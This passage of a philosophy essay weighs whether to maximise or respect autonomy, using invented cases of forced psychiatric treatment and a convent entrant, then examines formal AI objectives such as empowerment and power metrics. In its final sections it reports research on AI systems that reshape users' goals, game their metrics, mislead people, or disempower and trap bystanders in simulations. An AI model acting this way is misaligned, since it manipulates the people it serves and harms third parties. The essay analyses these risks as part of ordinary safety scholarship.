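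According to the *incoherence objection*, the state can't consistently promote autonomy while refusing to promote valuable ways of life. The reply is that the two are on different levels, since promoting autonomy doesn't mean promoting any particular use of it. Sebastian Nye complains that this difference is merely structural and that autonomy looks like an arbitrary exception. Latkovskis thinks the language of capabilities makes the difference more substantial. In his example, when we hear that Joel lives autonomously, we learn how he has been living but not what he has been doing.

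Latkovskis is right that the two policies are consistent. A school can teach cooking without recommending any dish. But the example of Joel doesn't show as much as Latkovskis needs. If we heard that Joel had been doing whatever his father thought best, we wouldn't know what he had been doing either. The capability to run one's life by one's father's judgement also ranges over all one's other capabilities, and a government could promote it without favouring any career or religion. Nobody thinks this would justify training adults to obey their fathers. So being a meta-capability can't be what justifies promoting autonomy, and we must already think it is better for people to use their own judgement than their fathers'.

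The third objection, Jonathan Quong's *collapse objection*, is that a state that starts from a view about the good life will end up steering people towards good choices, since it can subsidise or encourage some options without closing off the others. Colburn replies that steering makes people less responsible for how their lives go, and that autonomy requires responsibility. Latkovskis prefers to appeal to recognition. He says he may try to persuade a friend to become a Buddhist, but may not trick her into a meditation retreat or wear her down until she goes, because the final decision about her life is hers. When a state steers people, it likewise implies that they can't be trusted to choose well.

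This is a good reason for a state to hold back, but it also applies to Latkovskis's own first step. Saying that an adult lacks the meta-capability means saying that she can't be trusted to choose for herself. Treating Ruth against her will involves that judgment, whereas most of the policies he has in mind, such as reducing material inequality and teaching pupils to examine their beliefs, don't involve it about any particular adult. He also admits that other considerations may outweigh the reason against steering, but *J* leaves that reason out altogether.

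Premise 4 is therefore true only in a limited sense. The first step favours no job, faith or kind of marriage, but it favours a life that someone has thought about over one that she hasn't. Claassen is more candid and calls his position *moderately perfectionist*, because it rests on the view that freedom and autonomy are good but is neutral about other values. That description would fit Latkovskis's theory too.

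### Enough judgement, or as much as possible

Someone who accepts the whole defence still has no reason to maximise autonomy, because the defence only requires making sure that people have enough of it. Latkovskis and Nussbaum both want to bring everyone up to a threshold. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the idea behind Claassen's threshold is that justice requires navigational agency, "not super-navigational agency".

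We can write the difference down. Let *C<sub>t</sub>* be a person's capability for judgement in the stretch of life *t*, and let θ be the threshold. A helper who wants her to have enough will try to reduce her expected shortfall,

$$S(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max(0,\ \theta-C_t)\right]$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that θ is 5. Ruth is at 3 this year, so she falls short by 2, and the helper has a reason to reduce that shortfall. The deferential wife is at 7, so she has no shortfall, and raising her to 9 would leave *S* at zero. But it would increase *J* if the extra ability led her to direct more of her own actions. Someone who only wants people to have enough can leave her alone, along with the monk and probably Len, but a maximiser still has a reason to increase the autonomy of all three.

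If a government counted only how many people were above the threshold, it would help someone just below it before someone far below it. Claassen avoids this by giving more weight to people who are further below. He also wants equality in goods whose value depends on how much of them other people have, and he limits what people can claim if they don't do their share. His reviewer finds this complicated, but none of it amounts to maximising each person's agency.

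Premise 1 is only that a person needs her own judgement to exercise her capabilities as her own, and someone at 7 already has that. A defender of the objective might reply that ownership comes in degrees. If good judgement makes Ruth's choices hers, perhaps better judgement makes them more fully hers, and there would be no natural place to stop. This may be right about the degrees, but the objective requires another premise, that more ownership is always worth having, however much of other goods is lost. Nothing in the idea of a meta-capability supports that premise.

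The defence also doesn't match the objective. It supports the *ability* to direct one's life, which Sen would call a capability, while the objective maximises a functioning, because *A<sub>t</sub>* scores self-directed *action*. A woman who could judge for herself but mostly lets her brother decide already has everything that the first step supports. She would still score low on *J*, so the helper would have a reason to get her to use her judgement more.

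Capability theorists usually try to avoid promoting functionings, because they want people to be free not to use their opportunities. Claassen (2014), in *Capability Paternalism*, calls a capability theory paternalist to the extent that it requires governments to promote particular functionings instead of the corresponding capabilities. He finds five categories of such promotion that are more or less unavoidable. Compulsory schooling is an obvious candidate, since children need to learn some things to have much choice later. But these are supposed to be exceptions, and someone following the autonomy objective would promote a functioning all the time. Brune (2018), in *Capabilitarianism without Paternalism?*, describes the freedom to choose between lifestyles as a second-order competency. Changing the objective to score that competency instead of its use would make it less intrusive, but maximising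 the competency would still go beyond what the defence supports.

### Overruling people who fall short

Ruth is below the threshold in the example, so the difference between having enough autonomy and having as much as possible doesn't protect her. Latkovskis would let the state interfere with a person's choices for her own good only when she seems to lack the meta-capability. The aim would be to repair her autonomy rather than improve her choices, although he accepts that this may in practice mean compelling her to change what she does.

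Latkovskis considers a patient who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds. He thinks the refusal lacks moral authority if the patient holds the belief because of manipulation or peer pressure, or would give it up if he could reflect on it critically. He concedes that doctors would find it nearly impossible to settle this at the bedside. But he would let them interfere when there is enough evidence that a choice isn't autonomous, and also when it is merely unclear whether it is. For Ruth that would be a large change from English law, under which the decision stays with her unless somebody proves that she lacks capacity. Allowing interference in unclear cases is also hard to reconcile with his own view that there should be no presumption in favour of paternalism about health.

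The argument then depends on how we measure the meta-capability. Meyers's seven skills don't mention consent, so we can use them to describe competence without circularity. But Latkovskis doesn't say how much of each skill a person needs, or whether she needs all seven. Ruth reasons adequately, and she shows some skill at resisting pressure by holding out against her psychiatrist. But she would do very badly on self-nurturing, since people with severe depression often can't believe that their lives are worth the effort. If doing badly on that one skill were enough to make a person incompetent, many depressed patients who pass the usual test of capacity would lose the right to refuse treatment.

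Latkovskis also comes close to using people's choices as evidence against them. He says that when someone identifies with oppressive and unjust norms, we may question her authority to endorse them. He thinks it extremely unlikely that anyone with real self-mastery would choose subservience, and compares this to the possibility that we are all brains in vats. An assessor who believed this would take the deferential wife's way of life as strong evidence that she lacked the skills, before testing any of them. This is much like the "outcome" approach to capacity. To avoid it, the assessor would have to test her memory, imagination and reasoning on matters unconnected with her marriage, and accept the result if she did well.

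If Ruth's psychiatrist tests her fairly and finds that she lacks several of the skills, he has shown that she needs help and perhaps that her refusal doesn't settle the matter. But that alone doesn't give him permission to treat her.

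## Should autonomy be maximised or respected?

Ruth may need help to direct her own life and still have a claim to refuse that help. Her autonomy can be understood as a good that other people can promote, much as they promote her health, or as a claim that they can only honour or violate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joel Feinberg found that philosophers use "autonomy" for at least four things: the ability to govern oneself, actually governing oneself, an ideal to live up to, and the rights that go with a person's sovereignty over herself. A helper can try to give Ruth more of the first three, but he respects her rights mostly by not doing certain things.

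### Mill's slave

The best-known precedent for promoting autonomy comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), although Mill never used the word "autonomy" there, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Mill thought society should generally leave adults alone when their choices put only themselves at risk. He made an exception for a man who contracts to sell himself into slavery, and thought the law should not enforce the contract. He argued that we leave people's choices alone out of regard for their liberty, and that this can't be a reason to hold a man to a choice that gives up all his later free choices.

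The passage can be read as comparing amounts of freedom. If the man signs at thirty and lives to seventy, he loses forty years of freedom through a single free act. In his 1972 paper on paternalism, Gerald Dworkin drew from the passage the narrow principle that we may restrict a person's liberty to preserve a wider range of liberty for that person. The autonomy objective is much broader. Under it, a helper may also act to increase a person's self-direction, and any net gain is sufficient reason to do so.

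Mill can also be read as saying only that the usual reason for honouring a choice no longer applies, without adding up how much freedom a person would have. His remarks on Mormon polygamy fit this reading better. He strongly condemned the practice but opposed suppressing it by force because it was "voluntary on the part of the women concerned in it". Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, criticises Mill for treating this as decisive without asking how the women came to agree. The criticism seems fair. But if Mill had been trying to maximise people's years of freedom, he would have had ample reason to support interference in Utah, and he opposed it.

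The exception is also about enforcement. A court that refuses to send a runaway back to his master leaves him free to go back on his own. Mill's argument alone would not justify stopping him.

Feinberg rejected the idea of maximising autonomy. He compared a person's authority over her own life to a state's sovereignty over its territory, which a neighbour violates even by a small, well-meant incursion that does some good. He thought a person's right to decide takes precedence over her own good, including her future freedom. He suggested that a state could still refuse to recognise slavery contracts, because it has no reliable way to tell which of them are voluntary. That reason would no longer apply if we could be sure that the person had chosen voluntarily.

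Many people stop agreeing with Feinberg when it comes to mental illness. Lillehammer (2012), in *Autonomy, Value and the First Person*, refers to work by Daniel Wikler and Danny Scoccia in describing a common argument that doctors may coerce people with severe mental illness to reduce a risk of harm, even though the same risk wouldn't justify coercing anyone else. He points out that anyone committed to respecting choices must explain the difference. A supporter of autonomy-preserving paternalism can answer that the illness has already reduced the patient's control over her life, and that treatment could give some of it back.

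### Ten years of Ruth's life

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth's psychiatrist looks ten years ahead and counts self-directed years. If she recovers she will have 8 of them, and if she doesn't she will have 2. Without treatment her chance of recovery is 0.5. Forced treatment raises it to 0.8 but uses up half a year of self-direction. The expected totals are

$$J(\text{respect})=0.5\times8+0.5\times2=5$$

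$$J(\text{treat})=0.8\times8+0.2\times2-0.5=6.3$$

Treatment comes out 1.3 years ahead, so a psychiatrist who follows the objective treats Ruth. It would come out ahead with any chance of recovery above about 0.58, only slightly better than 0.5. Since the real evidence on involuntary treatment is inconclusive, he may not be able to claim even that improvement. Ruth's refusal affects the result only through the half-year. If she had merely been hard to persuade, and treating her had taken away the same half-year, the result would be the same.

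Joan, another invented case, is a 41-year-old land surveyor who wants to join an enclosed religious order. She has visited it for six years and talked to two women who left, and nobody is pressuring her. If she joins, a superior will decide what work she does, what she reads and when she sleeps. Suppose she would have 2 self-directed years in the next ten if she joined, and 9 if she kept surveying. Stopping her might take away half a self-directed year, as with Ruth, leaving her with 8.5.

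The gain from stopping Joan is therefore 6.5 years, five times the gain from treating Ruth. A helper who follows the objective would first try to talk Joan out of entering the convent. If that failed, he would have far more reason to bar her from it, though she is healthy, than to treat Ruth for depression.

Most people will take this as a sign that something has gone wrong. Enoch agrees that a life under somebody else's detailed instructions lacks something valuable, and his example is a cult member who follows the leader's every rule. But he also allows that a person can be fully responsible for choosing a much less autonomous life. Autonomy makes a life better *other things being equal*, and for Joan they are not equal, because she thinks God is calling her.

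An obvious repair is to let the helper overrule only people who lack decision capacity for the choice in question. Joan has capacity, so she may join. Ruth may refuse if she has capacity, but if she lacks it, her psychiatrist chooses the option that gives her the most autonomy over the long term. This separates the cases as most of us want, and it broadly fits the law.

The drawback is that whether a refusal can be outweighed now depends on the capacity verdict. Two patients could have Ruth's illness and prospects, with one scoring just above the threshold on a test of capacity and the other just below. No expected gain could outweigh the first patient's refusal, but a gain of 1.3 years would outweigh the second's. A small difference in understanding doesn't seem enough to justify such a large difference in treatment. And if the psychiatrist both follows the objective and assesses capacity,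 he always has a reason to find that patients like Ruth lack it.

### Having the last word

A defender of the objective can dispute Joan's score of 2 by arguing that she obeys because she decided to, so her years in the order are as self-directed as her years of surveying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* acknowledges deep and continuing disagreement about the values behind lives of pure obedience, even when people freely embrace such lives. The defender has to take a side in that disagreement before he can score Joan's life.

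The two sides are scoring different kinds of autonomy, sovereignty and non-alienation, a distinction Enoch used to explain hypothetical consent. Joan might well get 9 for *non-alienation* in the convent, because the life there fits her deep commitments, but she gets 2 for *sovereignty* over her own days.

Enoch (2017) illustrates the difference by imagining that his daughter, worried about his health, refuses to pass him the salt. None of his deep commitments is at stake, and he may even agree with her about the salt. But it is his dinner and his body, so if he insists and she still refuses, she violates his autonomy. Someone trying to maximise his autonomy would probably side with the daughter, because he loses a moment of control but may gain extra months of life in which to make his own choices.

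Scoring non-alienation gives the right answer about Joan's choice to join, but the wrong one later. Suppose that in her third winter she quarrels about the laundry and wants to go home, although she still believes in the life she chose. Her superior would raise her non-alienation score by locking the gate. Enoch makes the same point about politics, arguing that a dictatorship would still be a dictatorship even if its laws happened to match everyone's deep commitments.

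So we might score sovereignty and fit with a person's commitments separately, then add the scores. Mikhail Valdman would object that something close to sovereignty has no value at all, though the salt example suggests otherwise. Enoch (2023), in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, thinks the full ideal of autonomy also requires a connection between the two. In his example, a man keeps kosher but has a weakness for bacon, and a cafeteria owner helps him by moving the bacon away from eye level. The man remains sovereign, because he can still take the bacon at no extra cost, and he eats what his commitments require. But a good explanation of why he ate what he did has to mention the owner. Enoch compares him to a skilled archer who hits the target by a fluke. The full ideal requires his life to fit his commitments *because* he had the say. Enoch leaves open whether the owner does anything wrong.

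This is a problem for anyone who tries to make someone else more autonomous. The more a helper does to make Joan's life match her values, the less the match is her own doing. The problem is greatest when he steers particular choices. Treatment that lets Ruth concentrate and make plans again can leave the later choices to her, so the objection doesn't rule out helping people become more autonomous. But a helper can't count a year as autonomous just because it turned out as the person would have wanted.

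### How autonomy looks from the inside

Neither woman is trying to maximise her autonomy. Lillehammer says that when things go well, autonomy is "reflectively transparent" to the person who is choosing. Someone buying toothpaste thinks about the toothpaste, not about exercising his power of self-government, and thinking about that would probably only fluster him. His friend, who sees that he is about to waste his money on an expensive brand, does have to think about autonomy. She may argue with him, but she normally stops short of taking the tube out of his hand, and so respects his freedom to make a mistake. It would hardly make sense for him to choose a tube *as a mistake* himself.

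Ruth is likewise thinking about the treatment and how much it frightens her, and Joan is thinking about God. If the psychiatrist tells Ruth that she stands to gain 1.3 self-directed years, he introduces something she hadn't been weighing. He can respect her refusal without deciding how much that gain should matter to her, but to maximise her autonomy he has to give it a weight, which may differ from the weight she would give it.

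People sometimes think about their own autonomy. Lillehammer mentions people whose freedom is under threat and people who no longer trust their own judgement. Someone who has constant panic attacks may hand over a range of decisions to another person and, in doing so, place a high value on autonomy. Enoch describes a woman who is choosing between two possible partners and believes her mother is the better judge of them. She may reasonably follow her own preference anyway, because it matters to her that the choice is hers.

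These cases suggest a more appealing version of the objective, in which the helper gives each person's autonomy as much weight as she does. He would then leave Joan alone, at least if she cares much less about running her own days than about her vocation. But he would be promoting what people care about, which for some people includes autonomy, rather than autonomy as such.

Enoch also considers whether autonomy is what Jon Elster calls an essential by-product, a state we can reach only by aiming at something else. Elster's example is spontaneity, and sleep is another familiar case. Enoch finds it quite plausible that autonomy is often like this. That would explain why Ruth can't become autonomous simply by resolving to be. It doesn't show that a helper must fail too, since a parent can often get a child to sleep when the child can't fall asleep by trying.

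### Raz and Dworkin on more and enough

The objective also assumes that more autonomy is better. Dworkin argued in an essay that more choice is often no better than less. Choosing takes time and information, and once people can choose, others hold them responsible for their choices. When a prenatal test becomes available, parents who decline it may have to explain why, which parents did not have to do before the test existed. An extra option can also put someone in danger. A robber has more reason to threaten a cashier who can open the safe than one who can't. Dworkin thought it matters that people have choices of their own, but he denied that every additional option makes them better off.

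Joseph Raz's account supports the same conclusion. He uses two examples to illustrate his requirement of an adequate range of options. A man trapped in a pit with enough food to survive can make only trivial choices, such as whether to eat now or later, or whether to scratch his ear. A woman shares a desert island with a fierce animal that constantly hunts her, so all her decisions are about staying alive. More options of the same kind wouldn't help either of them. Raz requires an *adequate* range, and once a person has that, another option need not make them more autonomous.

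Joan met all of Raz's conditions when she applied. She had the abilities they require, she could go back to surveying, and nobody was manipulating her. Her options are narrower inside the convent, and whether they stay adequate probably depends on how easily she can leave.

Raz's view is also difficult for a maximiser to use, because he thinks autonomy is valuable only in the pursuit of the good. A maximiser who accepts this should count a self-directed year only if the person spends it on something worthwhile. The helper would then need to know whether prayer is more worthwhile than surveying before he could reach any conclusion about Joan. Enoch suspects that autonomy is sometimes valuable even in the pursuit of the bad. If Enoch is right, the helper can keep counting every self-directed year, but then he must again conclude that he should stop Joan.

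### What the maximiser can say

The strictest solution is to treat autonomy as a *constraint*. Lillehammer explains that if autonomy is only a value, overriding it in one case must in principle be legitimate when doing so produces more autonomy overall. A constraint prevents this by ruling out certain means. He notes that it can be lexical, meaning that no gain justifies overruling the person, or have a threshold, meaning that a serious enough gain can.

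Suppose the threshold is 3 years. Ruth's gain of 1.3 years is too small, so the psychiatrist leaves her alone. Joan's gain of 6.5 years is large enough, so the helper stops her. The constraint therefore protects Ruth, whose judgement is in doubt, but not Joan, whose judgement isn't. A threshold of 7 years would protect both women, but only over a ten-year period. If Joan loses self-direction at the same rate for thirty years, the gain from stopping her is about 20 years, and the constraint no longer protects her.

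The lexical form avoids this but faces an older puzzle, which philosophers call the paradox of deontology. Suppose that if Ruth stays ill, a court will twice have to take decisions away from her, once about her money and once about where she lives. Treating her by force now would overrule her once and prevent both later overrulings. If overruling people is so bad, why not choose the course with less of it? *Personal Sovereignty and Our Moral Rights to Non-Interference* (2015) defends the "inviolability" answer, roughly that people have a higher moral standing if nobody may violate their rights even to reduce the total number of violations.

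That answer is most persuasive when someone proposes to sacrifice one person for five others. Ruth would bear the loss and also receive the benefit, so the psychiatrist isn't using her for other people's sake. But the psychiatrist would still be trading a loss in one part of her life for a benefit in another, and if she has capacity, she should be the one to decide whether to make that trade.

A helper who maximises autonomy within a constraint will also look for ways round it. If the constraint protects only people who currently have capacity, he can wait until Joan has a high fever and then cancel her application, so it must also protect decisions she made earlier. If it rules out only force, he can discourage her by scheduling all her visits to the convent for February, when the chapel is unheated, so it must rule out manipulation too.

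*Discounting* is a different sort of reply, and a weak one. Ruth's expected gain from treatment, before subtracting the half-year, is 1.8 years. Suppose it arrives evenly over the nine years after the first, at 0.2 a year, while the half-year's loss falls entirely in the first. Treating her is then the worse course only if

$$0.2\,(\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots+\gamma^9)<0.5$$

which requires γ below about 0.73. At that rate a year at the end of the decade counts for about 6 per cent of a year now, and it would be odd to call the aim long-term. Discounting does nothing at all for Joan. If her self-direction is spread evenly, she has 0.9 of a year outside the convent in every year and 0.2 inside. Even in the first year, when stopping her costs half a year, she does better outside.

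The maximiser might instead *count the loss a woman suffers when somebody overrules her*, in addition to the half-year. There is such a loss. Enoch reports that Raz thought coercion could be bad because of what it symbolises, even when it doesn't reduce a person's autonomy. An extra penalty of 2 years would protect Ruth, and one of 7 would protect Joan as well. But we have already subtracted the self-direction that each woman loses, so the 7 years must measure something else, and it is hard to see any basis for that figure except the wish to leave Joan alone.

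Any finite penalty for overruling Ruth can also be outweighed by the penalties it avoids later. If each occasion counts as a loss of 7 years, forced treatment now that prevents two later court orders loses 7 years and saves 14. Making the penalty infinite doesn't turn it into a constraint either, because the helper would still overrule her once to prevent two later occasions. He would also sacrifice everything else in her life to make it very slightly less likely that anyone would ever overrule her.

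The remaining reply is to aim only for enough autonomy, which is all the meta-capability argument supported. Suppose enough is 6 self-directed years in ten. If the psychiatrist respects Ruth's refusal, she has a 0.5 chance of falling 4 years short, an expected shortfall of 2 years. If he treats her, she has a 0.2 chance of ending up with 1.5 years, which is 4.5 short, so the expected shortfall is 0.9 years. He still treats her. Joan would fall 4 years short in the convent and not at all outside, so he still stops her. The result changes for Joan only if we measure her *ability* to direct her life instead of how much she uses it, because she keeps that ability in the convent, provided that she can leave.

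With the figures used here, the versions compare as follows:

| Version | Ruth | Joan | Is it still a maximising objective? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sum | Treat | Stop | Yes |
| Overrule only without capacity | Depends on the verdict | Leave alone | Yes, among the permitted courses |
| Threshold constraint of 3 years | Leave alone | Stop | Yes, and without limit once the gain is big enough |
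| Lexical constraint for everyone | Leave alone | Leave alone | Yes, but only among courses that overrule nobody |
| Discounting at γ = 0.7 | Leave alone | Stop | Yes |
| Penalty of 7 years | Leave alone | Leave alone | Yes, of a total that includes the penalty |
| Enough self-directed years | Treat | Stop | No, though the helper still minimises a shortfall |
| Enough ability to direct one's life | Treat | Leave alone | No, for the same reason |

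The lexical constraint is the most protective of these, but it still allows much of the objective to be pursued. A helper could offer Ruth better treatment, pay for her sister's train fare, or make sure Joan has somewhere to live if she leaves. But if the constraint applied to everyone, it would also forbid treating the man who refuses antibiotics because he thinks the nurses are poisoning him. Most people therefore prefer to tie it to capacity, despite the sharp cut-off this creates.

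Lillehammer's work suggests that people who are not self-governing need not lose all claim to have their choices respected. He separates *agent autonomy*, which is self-government, from *choice autonomy*, which is freedom from coercion over a range of reasonable options. A patient with advanced dementia may not be self-governing but may still have choices that others can respect. He lists eight reasons for respecting them, including that frustrating a person's wishes is unpleasant for her, that respecting them may help her to become self-governing, that she may have many but not all of the features of a self-governing agent, and that she is another human being. He thinks some of a person's interests in choosing are important enough to put others under a duty, even if she cannot bear duties herself.

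If so, people without capacity should still have a constraint in their favour, though a weaker one. Suppose that nobody may overrule a capable patient for her own sake, and that overruling an incapable one requires an expected gain of at least 2 years. Ruth's psychiatrist, who expects a gain of 1.3 years, should then leave her untreated whether or not she is judged to have capacity. For a patient with an expected gain of 5 years, the decision would still depend on that judgement.

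## What do formal versions of the objective measure?

Ruth's psychiatrist can roughly estimate how much self-direction she would regain, but a machine pursuing the autonomy objective would need an exact rule for scoring it. Several research groups have proposed such rules for AI systems. Each scores something easier to compute than self-directed action, so a system could raise the score without making anyone more autonomous.

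Three tests help to show what a score leaves out. If the score would change because somebody had implanted the person's values, it depends on authenticity. If it would fall when she lost the capacity to make decisions, it depends on competence. If it would change because she refused the help, she has at least some say over what the helper does.

### Scoring agency separately

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, gave an early argument for making AI systems preserve people's long-term agency. They object to the common aim of building systems that do what people intend:

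1. Such a system looks for actions that people will judge acceptable.
2. People's intentions and judgements depend partly on their surroundings, which increasingly include the system itself.
3. People may not notice that they are losing control, because they can go on feeling in control without it.
4. It is often easier to make people's goals simpler and more predictable than to solve their problems.
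5. So a capable system will tend to change people's goals, even if it seeks no power for itself.

They conclude that designers must score agency separately from how well the system satisfies people. Step 4 is the least secure. In their simulations, AI systems drastically changed people's values even when other influences were ten to a hundred times stronger. The simulations show how the change could happen, but not how likely it is in the real world.

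Their basic agency score adds up what each goal available to a person contributes to her long-term well-being, taking into account whether she can achieve it. They multiply the new value of any goal that has become less valuable by a penalty factor, so that a large gain in one goal doesn't hide the loss of another.

As written, the penalty has no effect when a person loses a goal completely, which is the case it was meant for. The lost goal has a value of 0, and multiplying 0 by any factor still gives 0. Suppose painting and travelling are worth 4 each to Ruth, and an action raises painting to 9 but makes travel impossible. Her score rises from 8 to 9 whatever the penalty is. Subtracting twice the fall in value would fix this, because the new score would be 9 − 8 = 1.

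More importantly, Mitelut and colleagues count only goals that promote well-being, which makes the score substantive. Someone has to decide whether the deferential wife's goal of serving her husband counts. They want AI systems to do more and more of this evaluation, and even think it quite feasible that a system that chose people's goals for them would be safer than one that pursued the goals people had chosen.

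### Empowerment

Other researchers avoid judging goals by leaving them out altogether. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined *empowerment*, the maximum information that a person's actions can carry about later states of the world:

$$\mathfrak{E}=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S')=\max_{p(a)}\left[H(S')-H(S'\mid A)\right]$$

*A* is the person's action or series of actions, and *S′* is the state that follows. *H*(*S′*) is an observer's uncertainty about that state, in bits, and *H*(*S′* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows what the person did. The maximum is over every probability distribution *p*(*a*) by which the person could choose between actions.

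Ruth is in a lift with four buttons, each of which reliably takes her to a different floor. If she presses one at random, an observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about where she will end up, and seeing which button she pressed removes all of it. Having four distinct reachable outcomes gives her log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits. If two buttons lead to the same floor, she has log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.6 bits. If the lift stops at random whatever she presses, she has none.

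A helper can increase empowerment without knowing where Ruth wants to go, but the influence it adds may be useless to her. A radio with 1,024 settings, each producing a slightly different hiss, would give her 10 bits of empowerment, five times as many as the lift. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant maximising empowerment can prefer this sort of useless influence to an arrangement that lets a person attain every goal she might have.

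They also show that it isn't enough for her actions to reveal her goal. Suppose somebody rewires the lift so that each button takes her to a different wrong floor. An observer who knows the wiring can still work out where she wanted to go, but she never gets there. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that empowerment, the revealing of goals or the power to attain them would be a safe objective on its own.

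### Assistants that try to empower people

In 2020 Yuqing Du and colleagues built an assistant that estimated a person's empowerment from how widely the outcomes varied when she acted at random. Later methods mostly use *effective empowerment*, the information carried by the actions a person actually tends to take. This is easier to compute but a strange measure of autonomy. If Ruth always presses the button for the floor where she lives, an observer learns nothing new from her press and she scores 0 bits, while someone so confused that she presses at random scores 2. Averaging over many situations makes this less extreme, but a settled person still tends to score lower because she is predictable.

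Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, turn this to practical use. Their method, Empower, trains a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the decisions to the programmer:

1. They take an existing program and cut it at a random point.
2. A language model estimates how probable the next stretch of the program is.
3. They keep the longest stretch whose probability stays above a threshold.
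4. They train the assistant to suggest that stretch and then stop.

Eighteen programmers each spent 15 minutes with this assistant and 15 with an untrained one whose suggestions had a length limit, without knowing which was which. Seventy-eight per cent said they preferred to use the Empower assistant (*p* = 0.015). The programmers accepted 8.08 per cent of its suggestions, against 6.18 per cent of the other's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from it. Only 61 per cent found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. When a language model simulated the programmer, Empower raised the rate of correct solutions by an average of 192 per cent over a baseline trained by ordinary imitation.

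People may have preferred this assistant partly because its suggestions were shorter, since the other assistant's were almost twice as long. The tasks were also all competition problems. The experiment does suggest that people like an assistant that stops when a decision comes up. But we can't tell from 15 minutes whether a programmer who used it for five years would get better at design or lose basic coding skills.

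Empowering one person can also disempower another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put a user, a bystander and an assistant in small simulated grids with boxes that could block the way. The assistant learned to increase the user's effective empowerment over the next three steps. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, it reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27 to 56 per cent of the layouts, depending on which actions it could take. In some layouts it stood on the square the bystander was trying to reach, and in others it left the bystander trapped in a corner.

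Assistants that instead inferred the user's goal and pursued it harmed the bystander more often, in 49 to 96 per cent of layouts. The highest figure was for assistants that could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. They also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. It increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced it, but the user reached fewer goals. They found no obvious way to decide how much weight to give each person.

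### Power as the ability to reach goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, put goals back in, but *possible* goals rather than the ones a person has. Their objective has several layers. For a person *h* and each possible goal *g*, an AI system, which they call the robot, estimates *V<sub>h</sub>*(*g*), the probability that she would attain *g* if she pursued it. Her individual power is

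$$W_h=\log_2\sum_{g}V_h(g)^{\zeta}$$

If she can attain any of *k* goals with certainty, her power is log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits, so four goals give 2 bits, as with the lift. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which makes the measure averse to risk. With ζ = 2, two certain goals give 1 bit, while four goals, each with a 50% chance of success, give log<sub>2</sub>(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

The estimates also allow for *limited rationality*. The robot assumes that a person acts partly from habit and partly by choosing between her options with some error, and a parameter β measures how reliably she picks the action that serves her goal. This affects how many options the robot offers. If each option leads to a different goal, the best number is about

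$$k\approx\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

With ζ = 2, the robot would offer someone with β = 3 about 19 options. If depression lowered Ruth's β to 1, the robot would offer her about two. So short a list might be a kindness when she is choosing lunch, but if the robot underestimated her, it would deprive her of choices she could manage.

The robot combines everybody's power at a given moment into

$$U=-\Big(\sum_{h}2^{-\xi W_h}\Big)^{\eta}$$

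and aims at a large discounted total of *U* over time. The parameter ξ makes it *averse to inequality* between people, so a bit of power counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. The parameter η makes it prefer power that stays fairly even over time. The robot also maximises only *softly*. It favours better-scoring actions without always taking the best one, because the score may have missed something important.

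Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small grid where a locked door separated a simulated person from her goal. The robot didn't know the goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that a robot can learn to help without guessing what someone wants, but the simulated world was very simple, and opening the door helped with almost every goal in it.

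In their 2026 version, Heitzig and Potham derive most of the formulas from stated axioms and add a separate parameter for aversion to uncertainty about the future. They report no new experiments, but promise a companion paper with empirical tests. They also call on independent researchers to look for ways the approach could fail, since a robot might learn a convenient but inaccurate model of what people can do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention the related danger that a system may game the choice of which goals count.

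### Implanted values, lost capacity and refusal

The scores give these answers to the three questions:

| Score | If somebody implanted her values | If she lost capacity | If she refused the help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mitelut and colleagues' agency score | No change, if the same goals stay within reach | Falls, if she is less able to achieve them | No change, though her disapproval lowers a separate term |
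| Empowerment | No change | No change, if her actions could still have the same effects | No change |
| Effective empowerment | Changes only if she becomes more or less predictable | May rise or fall | Changes only if she becomes more or less predictable |
| Heitzig and Potham's power | No change, if she could still pursue other goals | Falls | No change |

None of the scores depends on whether a person's values are her own. The philosopher Carina Prunkl distinguishes threats to *authenticity*, such as manipulation, from threats to *agency*, such as having fewer options. These measures deal mostly with agency. If a hypnotist made Len love smoking, Len's power on Heitzig and Potham's measure would stay the same, as long as he could still have quit as easily as before.

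The measure captures Len's original problem. If he pursued the goal of not smoking, he would probably fail because of his habit, and that lowers his power. But Frankfurt's willing addict, who is glad of his craving, would lose exactly as much power. So the measure reflects self-control, which is part of competence, but not whether a person endorses the desires he acts on.

Leaving out people's actual goals has one advantage. Unlike a helper who scored endorsement, Heitzig and Potham's robot would gain nothing by getting a resentful wife used to her position, because she would be no more able to attain any goal. It therefore has little reason to simplify people's goals, which was Mitelut and colleagues' main worry. But Heitzig and Potham admit that it might still mislead people about each other's behaviour if false beliefs would help them achieve more. They reply that designers could add a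 penalty for such errors.

The parameter β is a matter of degree, like the scalar measure of capacity that Fogal and Schwan propose. But the robot uses β to predict success, and the objective includes no rule for when Ruth's decision should be final. Since β can vary with circumstances, the robot also has a reason to create circumstances in which she is more rational, and treating her depression might well do that.

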